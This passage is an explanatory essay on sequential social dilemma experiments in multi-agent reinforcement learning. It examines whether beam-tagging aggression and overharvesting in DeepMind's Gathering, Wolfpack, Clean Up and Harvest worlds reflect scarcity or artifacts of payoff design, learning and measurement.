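# What sequential social dilemma experiments reveal about conflict among learning agents

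## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what would count as an artifact

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly. For example, each fishing crew that shares a stock gains from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every crew takes one. Game theorists long studied such situations as small tables of payoffs, in which each player makes a single choice to cooperate or defect. In 2017, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind put the same conflict of interests into simple video-game worlds and had programs, called agents, learn to play them by trial and error. They named these worlds sequential social dilemmas in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A sequential social dilemma plays out over many steps, so cooperating and defecting are learned courses of behavior.

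In one of the first of these worlds, two agents gathering apples learned to tag each other with a beam that temporarily removes the target from the game, although tagging itself earned no reward. In later worlds, agents depleted a shared resource. Leibo and colleagues interpreted the apple game as predicting that conflict may emerge from competition over scarce resources. But the researchers also chose the rewards, the beam and the learning method, and those choices may have contributed more to the conflict than scarcity did.

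### Four payoffs

With two players who each cooperate or defect, there are four payoffs to consider. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma when

- R > P,
- R > S,
- 2R > T + S, and
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than cooperating alone. The condition 2R > T + S excludes games in which the pair would earn at least as much by taking turns exploiting each other. The last line gives players a reason to defect. If T > R, a player gains by defecting on someone who cooperates, which game theorists call greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, which they call fear. Both terms refer to differences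 between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, explicitly sets aside their everyday emotional senses, which should also be set aside when the players are programs.

Three classic games show the combinations, with the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
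| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other gives way. The stable outcomes, where neither player gains by changing course alone (Nash equilibria), are the two in which one player exploits the other. Stag Hunt involves no greed, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is going to hunt. The only reason to defect is the worry that the partner will. Both hunting and both staying away are stable. Two players who stay away are therefore each giving the best reply to the other even though a better stable outcome exists, which makes "artifact" harder to define.

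### Learning by trial and error

The agents are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes part of the world, acts, and receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for an apple. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

The agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues chose, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would be worth practically nothing. If overharvesting does its damage slowly, γ can therefore determine whether the agent takes that damage into account.

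An agent also has to explore, because it can only learn what an action is worth by trying it. Leibo and colleagues had their agents start by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random moves to one in ten over the course of training. By firing its beam at random, an agent can first discover that a missing rival leaves more apples.

A Markov game describes a setting with several agents. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward for each agent. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and not on earlier ones. In most of these experiments, each agent sees only a limited area around itself.

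Most of the agents are independent learners, meaning each learns from its own reward alone and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Suppose agent A has learned that the north end of the orchard is a good place to pick. If agent B then learns to aim its beam there, the same step in the same spot brings A a worse result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that this effect is stronger the less agents know about each other's policies. Some basic learning methods provably find the best policy for a single agent in a finite world with fixed rules, but *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that performance degrades when several agents each apply such a method on their own, because the method doesn't account for the others' learning.

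Leibo and colleagues accept this as a kind of bounded rationality. They wanted to describe what happens when agents learn in a given way, not to design better learners. That aim is reasonable, but a result about independent learners may not carry over to agents that can anticipate one another.

### Cooperation as a property of policies

In a table game "defect" is an action, but in an orchard no single step is a defection, so the label has to apply to the whole policy. Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ), where M is a Markov game and Πᶜ and Πᴰ are non-overlapping sets of policies that count as cooperating and defecting, respectively. Given one policy from each set, two agents play M with every pairing of the two policies. Their long-run discounted payoffs are R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S and T when only one cooperates. The triple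 is a sequential social dilemma if there are states of the game from which these four payoffs satisfy the inequalities above. Researchers estimate the payoffs by averaging over many episodes, a procedure known as empirical game-theoretic analysis.

To sort policies into cooperative and defecting sets, Leibo and colleagues propose a measure of behavior, such as how aggressive a policy is, with two thresholds. A policy that scores below the lower threshold cooperates, one that scores above the upper threshold defects, and one in between belongs to neither set. Whether a world counts as a dilemma therefore depends on the measure and thresholds the researcher picks.

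*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to any number of players. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run on large language models, still uses this version. When k of the other agents cooperate, an agent earns C(k) by cooperating and D(k) by defecting. With N agents, the definition requires that C(N − 1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and that D(k) exceeds C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

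A graph of C and D against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with ice hockey players who would not take up helmets by individual choice. An invented example, in which five farmers share an irrigation ditch, shows how to read the diagram. Spending the day clearing the ditch reduces a farmer's own payoff by 3 but adds 2 to every farmer's harvest, including their own.

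| Other farmers who clear the ditch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from clearing it too, C(k) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Payoff from staying home, D(k) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The vertical gap between the lines is what a farmer gains by defecting instead of cooperating. The defecting line is 1 above the cooperating line everywhere, so greed and fear are both present and each farmer is tempted to stay home whatever the neighbors do. The ends of the lines show that the farmers get 7 each if all five work and 0 if all five stay home. The first farmer to quit gains 1 and reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 2.

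The outcome is different if the lines cross. If staying home paid more only at the left of the graph, a group in which everyone already worked would keep working. If it paid more only at the right, the group would settle at a mixture of workers and idlers. Du and colleagues also use the graph to find the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. In the ditch example that number is two, because when two people work, each gets 1.

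### Clean Up and the cost of keeping order

Clean Up is a standard many-player world. Agents collect apples from a field for a reward of 1 each. Waste builds up in a river away from the field and slows the growth of apples, which stops once waste covers about 40 percent of the river. In Hughes and colleagues' five-agent version, every episode starts with the river just past that point. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no direct reward and keeps the agent away from the apples. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) use a seven-agent version in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* and report that, under the default settings, pollution builds up faster than one agent can clear it.

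The clean river in Clean Up is a public good, which some agents must work to provide and all can enjoy. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or the apple patches in a world called Harvest, is hard to fence off, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts the burden on the cleaners in Clean Up, whose work benefits everyone, with the temptation to take too much, which every agent in a commons faces equally.

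Groups can defend either kind of resource by monitoring, which means finding out who has taken how much or broken which rule, and by sanctions, which are penalties that others impose on an agent for what it did. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a fining beam. Each hit reduces the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. If the fine drives an idler back to cleaning the river, everybody gets more apples, but only the agent that fired bears the penalty for firing, so each agent would do better to let another do the fining. This is called second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from monitoring and punishment while leaving others to do them.

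### Three senses of "artifact"

Calling the learned aggression an artifact might mean that the designer's payoffs and the available actions already make conflict the best reply. This would be an artifact of design. To look for it, a researcher has to work out the payoffs separately from what the agents happened to learn. Hughes and colleagues did this by removing some agents' ability to clean in Clean Up, stopping some agents in Harvest from picking apples where few were left, and plotting the earnings as Schelling diagrams. If defecting earns more than cooperating however many others cooperate, a selfish agent choosing between those two behaviors has a reason to defect regardless of how it learns.

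Researchers also pick worlds because the diagrams have this shape. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine fast simulations, uses the diagrams to verify that its worlds are dilemmas. Finding an incentive to defect in such a world is therefore unsurprising. Changing one detail while keeping the scarcity would be more informative, for example by penalizing agents for each use of the beam or giving them somewhere else to forage. If the fighting stops after such a small change, it was a product of that detail.

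An outcome is an artifact of learning when a better course was open to the agents and they missed it. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show that the learning rule alone can determine the outcome. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner repeatedly adjusts two probabilities, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and its chance of cooperating after the other defected, in whichever direction most improves its own payoff. When every learner adjusts at the same speed, the population ends in unconditional defection with payoffs near zero. When the game's payoffs stay the same but speeds vary around the same average, the population ends in generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and earns close to the most the group could get. The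 slow learners are still reciprocating when reciprocity becomes advantageous.

An agent's co-players in training can also affect whether it learns to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) found that self-interested agents learned to cooperate when they trained against a varied set of co-players.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained independent learners in eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Each agent receives a reward of 25 when they catch the stag together, 2 for a plant, and −1 for meeting the stag alone. The versions differed in starting positions and how the stag moved. In five of them, the agents learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three, all with a stag that moved at random, they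 gathered plants almost exclusively, and their combined reward was about 4 out of a possible 50. A randomly moving stag is presumably harder to corner, so the versions are not perfectly matched. Even so, neither agent could have done better by changing its behavior alone, because foraging is the best response to a partner who forages.

To test whether an agent could have done better by changing only its own behavior, researchers can freeze the other agents' policies, train a new agent against them, and see whether it earns more by behaving peacefully. To test whether the group could have done better together, they can start all the agents from cooperative policies, let each keep learning for its own reward, and see whether cooperation lasts. If it does, conflict was one of several stable outcomes, and the agents reached it because of how training unfolded. If cooperation breaks down, the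 incentives are the more likely cause, though a poor learner can also drift away from a policy that was earning it a good reward.

Finally, apparent conflict may be an artifact of how researchers measure and label behavior. Leibo and colleagues scored aggression in the apple game by how often agents fired the beam, so a shot at empty ground counted as much as a hit. Guo and colleagues score cooperation in their Harvest worlds by how many apples remain on the map. Yet *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes Harvest agents that keep the apples growing by using a time-out beam to shut rivals out, and those agents would look cooperative by an apple count. Labels can also overstate conflict. Willis and colleagues found that Clean Up policies labeled as cooperating and those labeled as defecting both tended to clean the river, though the cooperators typically started at a lower level of pollution.

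Better definitions help identify artifacts. *Fig* (2026), a system for eliciting particular behaviors in groups of agents, defines cooperation, exploitation and deception so that ordinary competent play does not qualify by itself. For the beam, the useful checks are whether shots hit anyone, whether the target loses apples as a result, and whether the firing stops when no rival is near or when removing one would bring no gain. If a conclusion reverses when the measure changes, it reflects the choice of measure rather than the agents' behavior.

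The three explanations can overlap. An agent may have a real incentive to defect, learn a cruder form of defection than it needed to, and receive a label that overstates both.

Somebody chose every payoff in a simulation, so "genuine" competition cannot mean conflict that owes nothing to design. A workable standard is that the agents earn reward only from the resource, act in ways that measurably reduce what their rivals collect, and gain more reward by doing so, given how the others behave. Other capable learners should arrive at the same behavior, and it should survive changes to the incidental details of the world as long as the resource stays scarce and contested. The agents need not have hostile intent, and competition can be genuine even when they have an incentive to fight. A crew that overfishes because every other crew does is also responding in the way that serves it best, and its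 competition is real. Competition is an artifact if the incentive for it exists only because of some oddity of the simulated world, with no counterpart in the commons that people actually share.

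## Two agents gathering apples or hunting prey

Leibo and colleagues built two games for their 2017 study. In Gathering, the apple game, agents learned to tag each other. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. The agents don't attack each other in Wolfpack, but the game helps show how much of the behavior depended on the numbers the designers chose and on what the agents could learn.

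### How the agents saw and learned

Both games take place on a flat grid. Each agent sees a small color image of the grid up to 15 squares ahead of it and 10 to either side. It has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps.

Each agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the image and puts out one number for each action. The number, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a when it sees s. Except when it is exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest number. The default network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new view s′, training adjusts the estimate:

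Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available next. The term with γ lets an unrewarded action gain value. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but if the views that follow tend to lead to more apples, their higher values pass back to the shot one step at a time. An untrained agent fires about once every eight steps by chance.

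In TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, a Bloomberg report from February 2017, Leibo said that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intent. An agent that returns to the orchard has no record that its rival removed it. It therefore cannot retaliate or reciprocate restraint as tit-for-tat requires, which rules out one of the best-known routes to cooperation in a repeated game.

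### Gathering

Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it. The beam travels in a straight line, and an agent hit twice is tagged and leaves the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging does not itself change either agent's reward, and firing only uses up a step. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to regrow and how long tagged agents stay out, then looked at behavior after 40 million steps of training, or 40,000 episodes.

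Aggression was measured as the number of beam actions divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and fired less where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

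The study calls removal time "conflict-cost". A longer removal harms the agent that gets hit and benefits the agent that fires, and the game had no penalty for fighting. The name is easy to misread because a high conflict-cost sounds like something that would discourage fighting.

An invented and much simplified example shows when tagging should pay. Suppose the orchard grows g apples per step and one agent can pick at most c per step. Two agents who share evenly get min(c, g/2) each, and an agent alone gets min(c, g). If the shooter spends k steps aiming and picks nothing meanwhile, and the rival then stays away for N steps, the shooter's net gain is

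N × [min(c, g) − min(c, g/2)] − k × min(c, g/2).

The table sets c at half an apple per step and k at 5 steps.

| Apples grown per step | Picked per step with rival present | Picked per step alone | Gained in 25 steps alone | Lost while aiming | Net gain | Net gain if removal lasts only 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
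| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the bottom row, apples grow fast enough to keep both agents picking at full speed. The rival takes no apples the shooter could have picked, so time spent aiming only reduces the shooter's harvest. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues found that in their most abundant orchards, even the agents most inclined to tag did not learn to do so. The last column matches their finding on removal time.

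The top row fits less well. When the orchard grows almost nothing, there is little to monopolize, so tagging gains less than it does in a moderate shortage. Yet the graph in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary of the study by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), shows aggression rising as scarcity increases. One reason is probably that agents give up less by firing. In the top row, a step spent aiming forgoes only a twentieth of an apple, so an agent waiting for something to grow might as well fire. Counting beam actions therefore cannot distinguish an attack that gains many apples from a shot that sacrifices almost nothing.

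If the count includes shots fired while the rival was away, a longer removal raises the score without any change in behavior, because the count is divided by fewer steps.

In the top two rows of the example, a single agent can pick everything the orchard grows, so tagging mostly moves apples from one agent to the other. The pair loses only the apples that go unpicked while an agent aims. Scarcity gives the agents more to fight over, but it also reduces the damage that fighting does to the total harvest. This affects whether the game is a social dilemma, which requires that both agents do worse when both defect.

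### From trained agents to a payoff table

To test whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues estimated R, P, S and T from simulated episodes. They used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as "cooperators", and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as "defectors". They repeatedly drew policies from the two groups and matched them against each other until the average rewards settled. This gave them a two-by-two payoff table for each combination of regrowth time and removal time, which they checked against the social dilemma inequalities.

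Most of the Gathering tables that passed the check were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent could attack out of greed, because removing a peaceful rival lets it take all the apples. It could also attack out of fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone in the orchard, while two aggressive agents each get some because they tend to take turns removing each other.

The labels "cooperator" and "defector" come from the agents' training conditions, but this does not make the result circular. The labels do not guarantee that defectors will earn more against cooperators than cooperators earn against each other, and the beam counts show that the two groups did behave differently. But the groups differ in more than aggression. An agent trained where apples were scarce may also have learned where to wait for the next one, while an agent trained where they were plentiful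 had no need to. When the two meet where apples are scarce, the defector could earn more partly because it knows how to forage there.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by training both kinds of agent in the same orchard, where apples returned after 40 steps and removal lasted 20, and varying the rewards instead. Defectors were rewarded only for their own apples, while cooperators also received half of whatever the other agent earned. The payoffs still formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent did better by being less cooperative, whatever the other did, but both did worse when both were less cooperative. Wang and colleagues also used actor-critic learning, so the dilemma does not depend on deep Q-networks. Their result covers only one setting of the two delays, however, and is little evidence about the rest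 of the range.

A second difficulty is that a cooperator and a defector from different orchards never trained together. To measure how much this can matter, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In a laser-tag game that paid a point for each tag, the swapped pairs earned 34 percent less than the original pairs on the smallest map and 72 percent less on the map with the largest drop. In an apple game without tagging, they earned only 0.3 percent less. Gathering has both apples and a beam, so its tables probably contain some of this distortion, mostly in the cells where an agent shoots.

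The tables also leave out every policy that is in neither group. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) points out that how much a player could gain by switching policies depends on which alternatives are available. An agent that picks peacefully until a rival comes within range and then fires first might do better than both the cooperators and the defectors. A two-by-two table can show that the defectors beat the cooperators, but not that aggression is the best reply in Gathering as a whole.

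### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf's reward is larger when both are within the radius. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward, and measured the average number of wolves present at a capture.

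In the hunting game, the average number of wolves involved in each capture rose with both the bonus for capturing prey as a group and the radius within which wolves shared the reward. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. Sometimes they found each other first and then went after the prey as a pair. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

Leibo and colleagues justify the team bonus by explaining that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can defend it better. The game doesn't simulate this. Its designers chose the size of the bonus, and other designers have chosen differently. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) uses a version in which at least two hunters must surround the prey, and each receives a reward equal to twice the size of the pack, so a pair earns 4 each. This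 rule removes the temptation to hunt alone, because a lone hunter cannot catch anything.

Suppose a wolf beside the prey can take it now for a reward of 1, or wait w steps for its partner and earn a bonus reward of b. Waiting is worth more if γʷb > 1. With the default γ of 0.99 and a wait of 30 steps, b has to exceed about 1.35. This assumes that the partner will come and the prey will stay put, so in practice the bonus would have to be larger. A designer can still change which choice is better by adjusting the bonus alone.

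The payoff tables support this. Leibo and colleagues followed the same procedure as in Gathering, taking cooperators from settings with a large radius and bonus and defectors from settings where both were small. They found all three classic games, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, in Wolfpack.

The effect of the capture radius is harder to interpret. A wider radius makes it easier to hunt together, but it also includes a partner who happens to be passing. The number of wolves per capture would therefore have risen even if the wolves had hunted exactly as before.

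### Patience, experience and network size

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues used the same games but varied the agents' discount factor γ, the number of past steps stored for training, and the number of units in the network. The store, which they call the batch, held either 100,000 or a million steps (100 or 1,000 episodes). Agents train on these steps but do not use them as memory during play.

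| Change to the agents | Tagging in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ (future rewards count for more) | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Fewer |
| Larger network | More | Fewer |

In Gathering, aiming takes time now and brings apples later, so it is worth more to an agent with a higher γ, which gives more weight to later rewards. This runs against the usual expectation that patience helps cooperation. Patience does help when the other player can punish a defection later, but these agents could not remember past defections.

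The same explanation does not work for Wolfpack. A wolf that waits for its partner also gives up a reward now for a larger one later, so a higher γ should make it more willing to wait. The experiment found the reverse, and Leibo and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps rewards far in the future are harder for a small network to estimate, and the wolves with a high γ learned less well, but these results alone are not enough to tell.

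A larger store of past experience gives an agent more examples of how its partner behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this improves an agent's dodging more than its aim, so tagging becomes less rewarding. In Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

Network size is the most interesting of the three because its effect reverses between the games. In Gathering, agents with larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity in the published comparison, while in Wolfpack they cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues explain the reversal by how hard each behavior is to learn. Picking apples requires almost no attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival twice requires close attention. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is easier to learn than arriving together. A larger network can learn the harder behavior, which is defection in Gathering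 and cooperation in Wolfpack.

This explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. They varied network size but not task difficulty. A direct test would be to make aiming easier, for example with a wider beam, and check whether small networks then tag as often as large ones.

REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a comment from a research project at Utrecht University, called it fairly obvious from the rules why the agents cooperate more in one game than in the other. But the comment reports the result backwards, saying that more complex strategies lead to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which suggests that the direction was not so obvious. Its broader point that everything depends on the game is correct, and Leibo and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

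### The "highly aggressive" AI in the press

The study uses "highly aggressive" to describe policies that fire the beam often, but press reports gave the phrase a different meaning. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* said that the AI turns to aggression when it "feels like it's about to lose". Gathering has no equivalent of losing, because an agent is rewarded for each apple it picks and gets nothing extra for finishing ahead of its rival.

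ScienceAlert also described agents that turned on each other as the apples began to dwindle, which suggests that their behavior changed during a game. But the study fixed the regrowth time within each setting and compared agents trained in different settings. The article added that aggression set in only with more complex networks, although the study reports highly aggressive policies before it compares network sizes.

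Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* was more careful. It linked intelligence to aggression, but it also reported that more capable agents cooperated more in Wolfpack. Together, the two results contradict the idea that greater capability by itself makes agents more aggressive. The article did misreport 40 million steps as 40 million "rounds", which overstates the number of games a thousandfold.

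### Design, learning and labels

Loukides (2017) argued most bluntly that the conflict was an artifact of design. In *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the publisher O'Reilly, he wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because agents that can fire lasers in a game will naturally fire them. Payne (2017), in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, likewise noted that DeepMind had given its agents the ability to shoot, and that the agents' reasons for cooperating differed from those that evolution gave humans.

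Loukides is right that the beam was a design choice and that its use needs no sinister explanation. But the agents had the same beam in every orchard, so its presence cannot explain why they used it much less when apples were plentiful or when a tag removed the rival only briefly. The incentive to remove a competitor, which came from scarce apples combined with long removals, can explain the difference. The study did not test a penalty for each shot or a second orchard to retreat to, so the lack of a penalty could have contributed as much to the conflict as scarcity did.

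The case that aggression is an artifact of learning is weaker in Gathering. If agents tagged each other because they had learned poorly, larger networks should have tagged less, but they tagged more. This evidence is indirect, because Leibo and colleagues did not train a new agent against a frozen rival. Peaceful play is possible in a game of this kind. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models wrote programs for ten agents in Gathering. When the models received measures of equality, sustainability and peace along with the reward, they wrote programs that divided the orchard into territories and attacked nobody. When they received only the reward, they wrote combat routines that wasted actions. But all ten agents ran the same program, so the experiment does not show whether a single agent could gain by attacking the others.

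In Wolfpack, by contrast, lone hunting fell when the wolves had larger networks or more stored experience, which suggests that some of it was a failure to learn how to hunt together. A wolf that takes the prey alone because it never learned to find its partner gets the same lone-hunting score as one that could have waited but did better by not waiting. And since the size of the team bonus alone can determine whether waiting is worthwhile, Wolfpack is poor evidence that hunters, or any other agents, tend to compete.

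Gathering is better evidence of competition, but of a limited kind. Each apple grows back after the same delay however much the agents pick, so they can fight over who gets the apples but cannot destroy the supply by overpicking, as fishing crews can by overfishing.

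## Twelve agents harvesting a shared resource

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game in which overpicking destroys the supply. In their commons game, which later researchers call Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Twelve agents share the main map. Each gains from picking quickly, but if all of them do, the apples soon run out.

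Leibo and Zambaldi worked on both this study and the Gathering study, which use the same apple reward, episode length and default learner. The beam is stronger here, since one hit is enough to remove an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't directly change any agent's reward.

### How apples grow back

The chance that a bare spot grows a new apple at each step depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. If that number stays the same and the chance is p, the expected wait is 1/p steps. The table gives Perolat and colleagues' rule and a later one from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced Melting Pot, a widely used collection of test worlds.

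| Apples within two squares | Chance per step, 2017 | Expected wait | Chance per step, Melting Pot | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

Under the 2017 rule, a patch with ten bare spots produces about one apple per step if each spot has at least five apples nearby. If agents thin the patch until each bare spot has only one or two apples nearby, the same ten spots produce one apple every ten steps. Agents that pick faster than the patch grows therefore also slow its growth, and the decline speeds up until the last apple is gone.

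Whether an agent should take that last apple depends on who else is around. Suppose one apple is left with ten bare spots near it. An agent that has the patch to itself should usually leave the apple, because a new one will appear after about ten steps on average and growth will speed up from there. If the agent expects a rival in five steps, there is only about a 40 percent chance of another apple growing by then, and the rival may eat whatever is there, while taking the apple now gives a certain reward of 1. One far-sighted agent cannot solve this problem by holding back, because the others will eat what it leaves.

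### Four measures of how a group is doing

One agent's reward is a poor measure of the state of the orchard, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the whole group. In these measures, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rⁱ is the total reward of agent i.

- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step, ΣRⁱ / T.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2N ΣRⁱ). It equals 1 if all agents earn the same. If one of twelve agents takes everything, it is 1/12.
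- **Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500. Steady picking that empties the orchard by step 500 gives about 250.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step. If twelve agents suffer 120 removals of 25 steps each in a 1,000-step episode, they lose 3,000 agent-steps between them, and peace falls from 12 to 9.

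Peace is a better measure of conflict than the beam count in Gathering, because shots at empty ground don't affect Peace. Sustainability is harder to interpret because it measures when agents ate, and a group can score well without any restraint, for example if its members have not yet learned to find apples quickly.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

At the start of training, the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across. The orchard stayed full throughout the episode, and efficiency was already near its peak. Over the first 900 episodes or so, the agents learned to head for places with many apples and to stop using the beam, which gained them nothing while apples were everywhere, so peace rose. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety".

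After about episode 900, the agents had become too good at picking apples. At the worst point, they emptied the orchard about 500 steps into each episode, and nothing could grow for the rest of it. Although each agent had been learning to increase its own reward, together they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents learned to tag a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. With further training, they tagged each other even as apples became increasingly plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability ended slightly above their starting levels. In this last phase, which the study calls "maturity", the orchard again lasted the whole episode.

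The early decline in tagging suggests that the later conflict was not simply an artifact of giving the agents a beam. They had the beam from the start, gave it up when it brought them nothing, and took it up again only after overpicking had created a shortage. Agents in Gathering also tagged least when apples were plentiful, but here the agents caused the scarcity themselves.

### Why fighting raised the harvest

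Agents can't pick apples while in time-out. In the example above, the 120 removals, or ten per agent, leave an average of nine of the twelve agents picking at any moment. With fewer agents picking, each patch keeps more apples and regrows faster, so the remaining agents can pick freely with less risk of stripping it. Tagging can therefore increase the number of apples that grow in the commons game, whereas in Gathering it could only shift apples from one agent to another or leave them unpicked.

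Perolat and colleagues checked this by training the agents without the beam. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. Although they kept learning, they did not learn restraint on their own, at least within the training they received.

A second control put a single learner on a small map where even an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The learner came close to the best possible route, which kept the apples growing. So the learning method and the discount factor do not prevent restraint. An agent can learn to leave apples for later when it gains from picking and also bears the whole loss from picking too much.

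The comparison with the twelve-agent runs is not exact, because they used a different and much larger map. Its designers laid it out so that one agent could not empty it but several could do so fairly easily. Since they built in both the crowding and the regrowth rule, some kind of collapse was expected. Willis and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the number of agents in a later version of Harvest, where results were best with only one agent.

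### Territories and inequality

If fewer harvesters are better for the apples, an agent that can keep everyone else out of one area should be able to harvest it sustainably. To test this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, explaining that an agent needed some advantage to exclude the others. Across repeated runs, the armed agent learned to hold a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other eleven agents, kept the stock of apples there healthy, and collected more apples than they did.

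The eleven unarmed agents had most of the map and generally stripped it of apples. The armed agent's lead is therefore partly due to how badly the others did. This run shows that an agent can learn to conserve apples once it controls access to them. It is weaker evidence that territories benefit a group, since eleven of the twelve agents were left with the depleted part.

The study then returned the beam to everyone and used walls to vary how easily agents could exclude each other. Four maps each had the orchard in four regions:

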